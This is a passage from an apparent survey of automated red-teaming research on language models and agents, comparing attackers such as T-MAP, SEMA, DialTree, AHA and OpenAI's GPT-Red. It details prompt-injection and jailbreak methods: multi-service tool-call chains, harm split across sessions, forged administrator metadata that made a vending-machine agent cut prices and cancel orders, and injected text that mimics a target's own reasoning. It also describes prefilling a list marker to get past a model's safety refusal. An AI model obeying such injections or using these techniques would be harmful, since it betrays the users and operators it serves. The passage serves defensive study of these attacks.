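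Agents also take several steps after a single message, reading a file, then writing a script, then sending an email. The harm can lie in the combination even when each tool call is ordinary. *T-MAP* (2026) searches for prompts that set off such sequences. It keeps a grid of 64 cells, one for each pairing of eight risks with eight attack styles, and each cell holds the best prompt so far. Each round has four steps:

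1. The system picks a cell with a successful prompt and a random cell to improve. A language model diagnoses why the successful prompt worked and why the other fell short.
2. Another model writes a new prompt for the second cell, using the diagnosis and a graph of tool calls. For each pair of consecutive calls, the graph records how often that step has worked and why it failed.
3. The agent runs the prompt, and the system adds the resulting tool calls to the graph.
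4. A judge decides whether the agent refused, hit an error, did part of the harm or completed it, and the better prompt stays in the cell.

The main test used GPT-5-mini as the agent, with tools for running code, messaging, email, web browsing and files. Each iterative method could try 300 prompts per set of tools. Comparing T-MAP with three of the four other methods makes it possible to separate the effects of two of its features. The figures are the share of final prompts that led the agent to complete the harmful task.

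| | Each cell improved by itself | Successful prompts reused across cells |
|---|---|---|
| **No record of tool calls** | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| **Uses the record of tool calls** | 15.6% | 57.8% (T-MAP) |

The record of tool calls helped much more when the attacker could also reuse prompts across cells. T-MAP completed the harm 25 percentage points more often than evolution without the record, but the agent's refusals fell by only 11 points. The rest of the gain must have come from attacks that the agent was already attempting but failing to finish. In a separate ablation, removing the graph lowered the completion rate from 58.4% to 45.7% and nearly doubled the share of runs that ended in a tool error.

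T-MAP also found more distinct successful sequences of tool calls, averaging 21.8 against 12.8 for evolution without the record. But at these rates, about 37 of T-MAP's 64 prompts succeeded, against 21 for the other method. Each method therefore found about six distinct sequences for every ten successes, and T-MAP found more in total because it succeeded more often. Two sequences can also exploit the same weakness, such as a willingness to obey someone who claims authority, and differ only in which tools carry out the request. Nobody has yet trained an agent to refuse one set of sequences and then checked whether the others still work.

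When the agent had tools from several services, 46% of the distinct sequences that T-MAP produced used more than one service, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. A developer who tested each service separately would miss all of these multi-service sequences, no matter how good the attacker was.

### Access and architecture

That blind spot comes from limited access. Access is what an attacker may send and observe: the number of turns, the tools it can use, the feedback it receives and whether it may open new sessions. Architecture is how the attacker decides what to send next. A planner cannot make up for missing access, and a flat attacker with the same access can reach the same failures, so the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn ones is not by itself evidence that a planner helps.

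Someone can divide a harmful project among several conversations or accounts so that each conversation is harmless on its own. A test that examines one session at a time will therefore record no failure. Detecting the failure would require an attacker that is allowed to open several sessions and a judge that reads them together. The fix would probably be monitoring that connects the sessions, rather than a change to the model.

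Several flat attackers, including Crescendo, already use multiple turns effectively. *SEMA* trains a multi-turn attacker without giving it any existing strategies. The scripts in MultiBreak come from models that have no planner and never read a reply. When Song and colleagues allowed one conversation per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, their scripts succeeded on 71.0% of goals, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming, which has a planner. This shows that a flat attacker can produce multi-turn failures, though not that the scripts are the better attacker, since they had the advantage of earlier selection.

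To separate the two influences, researchers have to vary the number of turns and the attacker's design independently. Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) come close in *FERRET*. Their attacker learns how to open a conversation from a log of past attempts, then continues it with text and images. It is unrelated to the prompt-ranking Ferret that Belaire and colleagues tested. They ran it against Llama Maverick with one turn and with three, and compared it with FLIRT, a single-turn attacker that also learns from earlier prompts, and GOAT, which holds conversations but does not learn how to open them.

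| | One turn | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| FERRET | 13.7% | 21.7% |
| Comparison attacker | 12.8% (FLIRT) | 18.1% (GOAT) |

Giving FERRET three turns instead of one added 8 points. Changing the design added 1 point with one turn, which could be chance, and 4 points with three. The number of turns therefore mattered more than the design on this target. The design comparison doesn't test planners, though, because in both FERRET and GOAT a single model chooses the technique and writes the message. A test of planners would need to compare a two-level attacker with a flat version of it, using one turn and then three. The planner would have a special advantage in conversation only if its lead were larger with three turns than with one.

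By human labels, the extra turns did more than provide extra attempts, but by Llama Guard's scores they did not. Llama Guard gave single-turn attacks a success rate of 13.7% and three-turn conversations 21.7%. At the single-turn rate, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 36% of the time, more often than the conversations did. Human labellers found violations in 6% of 250 single-turn attacks and 27.4% of 1,000 conversations. Three independent attempts at 6% would succeed at least once only 17% of the time.

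Mehrabi and colleagues also changed which past attempts the attacker learned from, while keeping the number of turns at three. When it learned only from its successes instead of a random mix of attempts, its success rate rose from 21.7% to 33.0%, a larger gain than the extra turns had produced.

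## Attackers trained as a single policy

Single-policy attackers that learn from their own successes, such as FERRET, can repeat them. When OpenAI released *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, it wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work. GPT‑Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, has no separate planner either, but it found at least one technique new to its developers.

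### How GPT‑Red searches

GPT‑Red is a single model that started from the weights of GPT‑5.5. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out working notes before it acts. It has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write files and run code. The other inserts a draft attack into the target's task, runs the target and returns the results, which can include the target's actions, a judge's feedback and the probabilities the target gave to its tokens. GPT‑Red can revise and retest its draft, and only the final version it submits counts.

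The attacker can change only what a realistic outsider could, such as one search result or a few unimportant files. An attack that breaks this rule receives no reward.

The terminal lets GPT‑Red run small experiments. In one transcript OpenAI published, GPT‑Red wrote a program that sent five variants of an attack to the target five times each and counted the outcomes. In another, it worked out a target's secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possible values, much as the letter-by-letter leak extracts a discount code.

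OpenAI trained GPT‑Red through self-play, in which it learned at the same time as the models it attacked, called defenders. In each round, the system picked a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place to put the attack. GPT‑Red tested drafts of the attack and submitted one. It earned a reward if the attack achieved the goal, and the defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. OpenAI used about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT‑5 model, which makes this the largest published safety training run.

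Self-play makes old attacks stop working. In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker switched to another. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system's instructions early on, and began imitating the target's own reasoning only later.

OpenAI also measured how much the querying tool helps without training. A fixed model had to write a user message that made the target break a higher-priority instruction. It either made independent attempts or queried the target the same number of times in sequence, seeing the earlier results as it went. Sequential querying succeeded more often, especially with many queries. A single model can therefore use feedback well without a separate planner to interpret it.

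### Tests on unfamiliar scenarios and real systems

The main test used scenarios from a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT‑5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT‑Red's training. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

That gap doesn't measure skill alone, because OpenAI gives no matching budget for the human testers. A prompted GPT‑5.5 that wrote one attack without testing it did about as well as the humans. It did substantially better when it could query the target, and GPT‑Red did better still, even with the same number of queries. Since GPT‑Red began as GPT‑5.5 and had the same tool, this last difference is good evidence that training helped. Neither attacker had a planner. OpenAI cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT‑Red would miss.

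One test targeted OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT‑5.4 mini. Each attacker worked through ten unfamiliar data-theft tasks and could use what it learned on one task in the next. Over three runs each, GPT‑5.5 matched GPT‑Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT‑Red kept finding successful injections. This plateau suggests that more time alone would not have let GPT‑5.5 catch up quickly. But the test counted the tasks on which an attack succeeded, not the kinds of attack, so GPT‑Red may have succeeded on the harder tasks with better versions of the same techniques.

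GPT‑Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The consequences were new, but the attack relied on a false claim of authority, one of the oldest techniques in prompt injection. It used forged metadata to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

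### Text that imitates the target's reasoning

The strongest candidate for a new kind of failure is the attack from the customer-feedback example. The planted text copies the style of the target's working notes, cites a made-up policy and concludes that the harmful action is required. The target then continues as if it had reached that conclusion itself. OpenAI calls this a "novel class" of attack. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT‑Red's attacks.

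Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, independently designed the same attack to test a hypothesis about why prompt injection works. A chat system marks each piece of text with a role, such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning, and the role determines how much authority the text should have. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the role mostly from how the text sounds.

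Their experiments support this. When they rewrote the imitated reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An absurd argument in the original style, such as one citing the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for a plausible argument.

They also placed identical passages of ordinary web text under different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. They then applied the classifier to a conversation in which every passage, including the model's reasoning, carried the user marker. The classifier gave the reasoning an 85% probability of being the model's own and a 2% probability of being the user's.

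The attack clearly reaches the middle of the three grades of novelty, because imitating the target's private reasoning is a distinct way to build an injection. The case for the highest grade is that the attack also worked on targets that had learned to resist other attacks. In a data-theft test by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, and adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

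But the same research gives a reason to put both attacks in one class. Across 1,000 attempted ordinary agent injections, the success rate rose from 2% where the model was least confused about the text's role to 70% where it was most confused. People had already imitated user commands and system messages, so imitating reasoning may exploit a known weakness through a role nobody had thought to copy. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist the older attacks because the models have memorised them. If so, the earlier repairs were too narrow, and the fact that an attack still works after them does not show that it is a new class of failure.

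The middle grade is therefore the safer choice. A developer could settle the question by training a model on imitated user and system messages until new imitations of those roles stopped working, and then trying imitated reasoning. GPT‑5.6's recovery isn't enough to settle it, because the model was trained on many kinds of attack together.

### One defender or many

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, GPT‑Red's precursors often settled on a narrow class of strategies. This was also more likely when the attacker trained alone against a defender that didn't learn. Some of OpenAI's benchmarks collect attacks from runs that narrowed in this way. One run specialised in imitated reasoning, another in fake system messages, and another in short prompts exploiting ambiguous rules, so the benchmarks together cover several techniques even though each run produced little variety.

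OpenAI's solution was to train the attacker against many defenders, including some that were robust to different types of attack. Suppose there are three defenders, and each falls to a different one of three strategies 90% of the time and resists the other two. An attacker that always uses the same strategy succeeds in 30% of rounds. An attacker that first probes the defender and then picks the right strategy can approach 90%, so training rewards it for keeping all three. With only one defender, it could reach 90% with one strategy and would get no extra reward for keeping the others.

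In an early run against nine fixed defenders, OpenAI tested the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. Facing different defenders pushed the attacker to vary its attacks without a planner, as a list of techniques does in AutoPI.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. OpenAI gives no figures for the single-defender experiments and judged GPT‑Red's diversity by reading its attacks. An attack can also fail on another model because of its wording, even if the technique would work there. Nobody has published GPT‑Red's technique coverage, so it can't be compared with AutoPI or PIMiner on that measure. Some apparent successes also reveal little about the target. In one, a user's request for an answer in Chinese counted as breaking a rule against Unicode symbols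 because the rule and its automatic check were flawed.

The evidence is better on whether training repaired the failures GPT‑Red found. OpenAI let GPT‑Red search again, with its tools, for attacks on GPT‑5.6 in the competition scenarios, and GPT‑Red's average success rate was below 4%. The human attacks from the competition also failed on GPT‑5.6, after a person corrected one grading error. These results suggest that the human attacks exploited no weakness that needed a separate repair, although GPT‑5.6's other safety training may have helped, and old attacks are easier to resist than a new search.

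GPT‑5.6 still had other failures. On several sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. GPT‑Red finished training before it was used against GPT‑5.6, so an attacker trained against the newer model might find more failures. GPT‑Red was trained less on conversations and jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and its results provide little evidence about failures that take several turns.

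### A conversation written in advance

SEMA tests a single policy on those conversational attacks. The policy writes up to seven messages at once, before the target answers any of them. It has no strategy library, but its instructions fix one general approach, which is to ask for the same thing in a different way.

A safety-trained model tends to refuse this job. The researchers therefore begin its output with the list marker "1." and let it continue, then fine-tune it on its own lists. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward based on the target's last reply:

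R = ½ · alignment · (risk + detail),

where each score runs from 0 to 1. A dangerous, detailed reply with risk and detail of 0.9 earns 0.81 if its alignment with the goal is 0.9, but only 0.09 if it has drifted to another subject and its alignment is 0.1. A second term rewards correct formatting. In one ablation, removing alignment from the reward reduced the average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4%.

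With one attempt per goal on HarmBench, SEMA had higher success rates than the planner-based attackers. The target in this table is GPT-4o, and the columns use different judges.

| Attacker | HarmBench's own classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Crescendo | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| X-Teaming | 42.1% | 34.6% |

SEMA's lead over X-Teaming shrinks from about 35 points to 13 under the stricter judge. GPT-4o is also the fairest target for X-Teaming, because *SEMA* replays the messages X-Teaming wrote while talking to GPT-4o against every target. On Llama-3.1-8B, X-Teaming scored 22.0% and SEMA 70.6% by HarmBench's classifier, but X-Teaming's messages had been written in response to GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o's replies can change when the messages are replayed. Replaying doesn't hurt SEMA, because its messages don't depend on the target's replies. X-Teaming also had only one conversation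 per goal here, without the restarts that explain much of its advantage elsewhere.

The comparison shows that a flat attacker can produce effective conversations without a planner or feedback during the attack. SEMA's published examples are less impressive as discoveries, because they rely on two familiar techniques, gradual escalation and fiction. One version of SEMA moved from general questions to specific ones, and another, built on a larger model, asked for a scene in a novel. Both succeeded on goals where every other attacker in the comparison had failed.

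### Tree search without a planner

DialTree, the attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, reads the target's replies. During training, it writes four messages at each turn, sends each to the target and continues each conversation from the reply, for up to five turns. It drops branches that are malformed or off topic and keeps at most 32 per turn. Reinforcement learning then favours the choices that led to successful conversations. The attacker branches only during training and holds a single conversation when tested.

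DialTree was trained against a 1-billion-parameter model and succeeded on 85% of 200 HarmBench goals, averaged over ten other target models. AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses a strategy library, averaged about 59%. But AutoDAN-Turbo is a single-turn attacker, so X-Teaming, which the researchers did not test, would have been a closer comparison.

A controlled experiment in a smaller training setup is more informative. The same attacker averaged 77% with the tree and 69% without it, over the same ten targets. Better exploration added about 8 points without a second level, as expected from the robot experiments on hierarchy. But exploration has to be selective. On three targets, the tree without pruning averaged 51%, below the 66% for training with no tree.

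The researchers also read DialTree's conversations and report "new" strategies, including false pretexts, gradual escalation and switching between languages. They mean that these strategies were absent from the 397 example conversations the attacker started from. All three were already known to the field, and the researchers did not count how often each worked. This is evidence that a flat attacker can rediscover techniques absent from its examples, but it does not establish a new class of failure.

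### A research loop with two levels

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents AHA, an attacker built on the general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex. AHA has a two-level design, though it may look flat because one agent directs everything. This lead agent picks a test case, and a sub-agent commits to a hypothesis about why the target might fail before another sub-agent writes the attack. After the test, a third sub-agent compares the result with the hypothesis. Every ten rounds, a critic reviews the accumulated findings.

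Each hypothesis must include a condition that makes the failure possible and an observation that would refute the hypothesis. For example, one finding is that a target may make a series of harmless-looking edits that together remove a security check. AHA keeps a finding as a "concept" if it has at least three confirmations, at least one successful attack and a sufficiently high share of confirming results. In later tests, AHA picks a concept and writes one attack from it.

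With one attack per test case, AHA succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival. Part of this lead came from stronger attacker models. When AHA used the same model as four of its rivals, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the target, it tied the best of them on one benchmark and led by one case out of 98 on another and six out of 56 on a third. Removing the requirement for a refuting observation lowered the success rate by 13.4 points on average, so the quality of the hypotheses matters. But none of the ablations merges the sub-agent that forms the hypothesis with the one that writes the attack, so they don't measure the value of separating the two.

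AHA found 117 concepts, which Mao and colleagues group into eight families. The largest are false claims of authorisation, with 29 concepts, and harm split across steps, with 23. These families are closer to failure classes than most published categories, because each depends on a condition that a developer could remove. For the seven families found on one benchmark, a separate repair for each reduced the success of its attacks by 36 points on average. Mao and colleagues did not test whether repairing one family also stops attacks from the others, which would suggest that the families exploit the same weakness.

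### Imposed and learned hierarchy

GPT‑Red succeeds without a separate planner, but one could object that a reasoning model plans before it writes. GPT‑Red weighs strategies in its notes, tests them with programs, and carries out the one that worked in its final text. On this view, GPT‑Red learned a hierarchy, and "flat" describes only how OpenAI built it.

The objection is fair. These systems are evidence that developers don't have to build the split themselves, but not that choosing a strategy is unimportant. DialTree is a mixed case. It writes a short plan before each message, a format it learned from example conversations. During reinforcement learning, the share of its outputs missing either a plan or a message rose above 70%, until the researchers shielded the format from some of the updates. SEMA produces no plan apart from the messages themselves, so any hierarchy would have to be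 in its internal activations.

Besides making variety easier to enforce, an imposed split between strategy and execution lets designers hide information from the executor and reward the two parts separately. A learned split may not allow this.

To separate the two, researchers could train three attackers from the same reasoning model, with the same defenders, tools and feedback, and with equal limits on computing and target queries:

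| Attacker | How it chooses a strategy |
|---|---|
| Free reasoning | One policy writes notes and then the attack |
| No written reasoning | One policy writes the attack immediately and uses the saved computing for more attempts |
| Imposed split | A planner passes a short strategy to a separately rewarded executor, which also knows the goal |

An experiment could compare three attackers: one that writes no reasoning, one that reasons freely, and one that must separate strategy from execution. Comparing the first two would show whether written planning helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the imposed split adds anything. The researchers would measure technique coverage until it levelled off, then repair the target against the free-reasoning attacker's successes and let all three search again. If only the attacker with the imposed split could still break the target, even when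 the others had many more attempts, it would have found a failure that learned planning had missed.

They would also need to check that the notes act as a planner, since a model can write a plan that has little effect on what it does next. Halfway through an attack, they could replace the strategy in the notes with one from another run and leave everything else unchanged. If the attacker followed the new strategy over several messages, the notes would be directing it. If it continued as before, its strategy would be coming from somewhere else in the model. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red responds well to high-level guidance from people, which makes it plausible that the attacker would follow the new strategy, but a model may respond differently to its own notes.

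Researchers could also use the shadow-agent design here by training the attacker that doesn't reason in writing partly on conversations from the one that reasons freely. This would show whether attackers need written planning only to find the attacks or also to carry them out.
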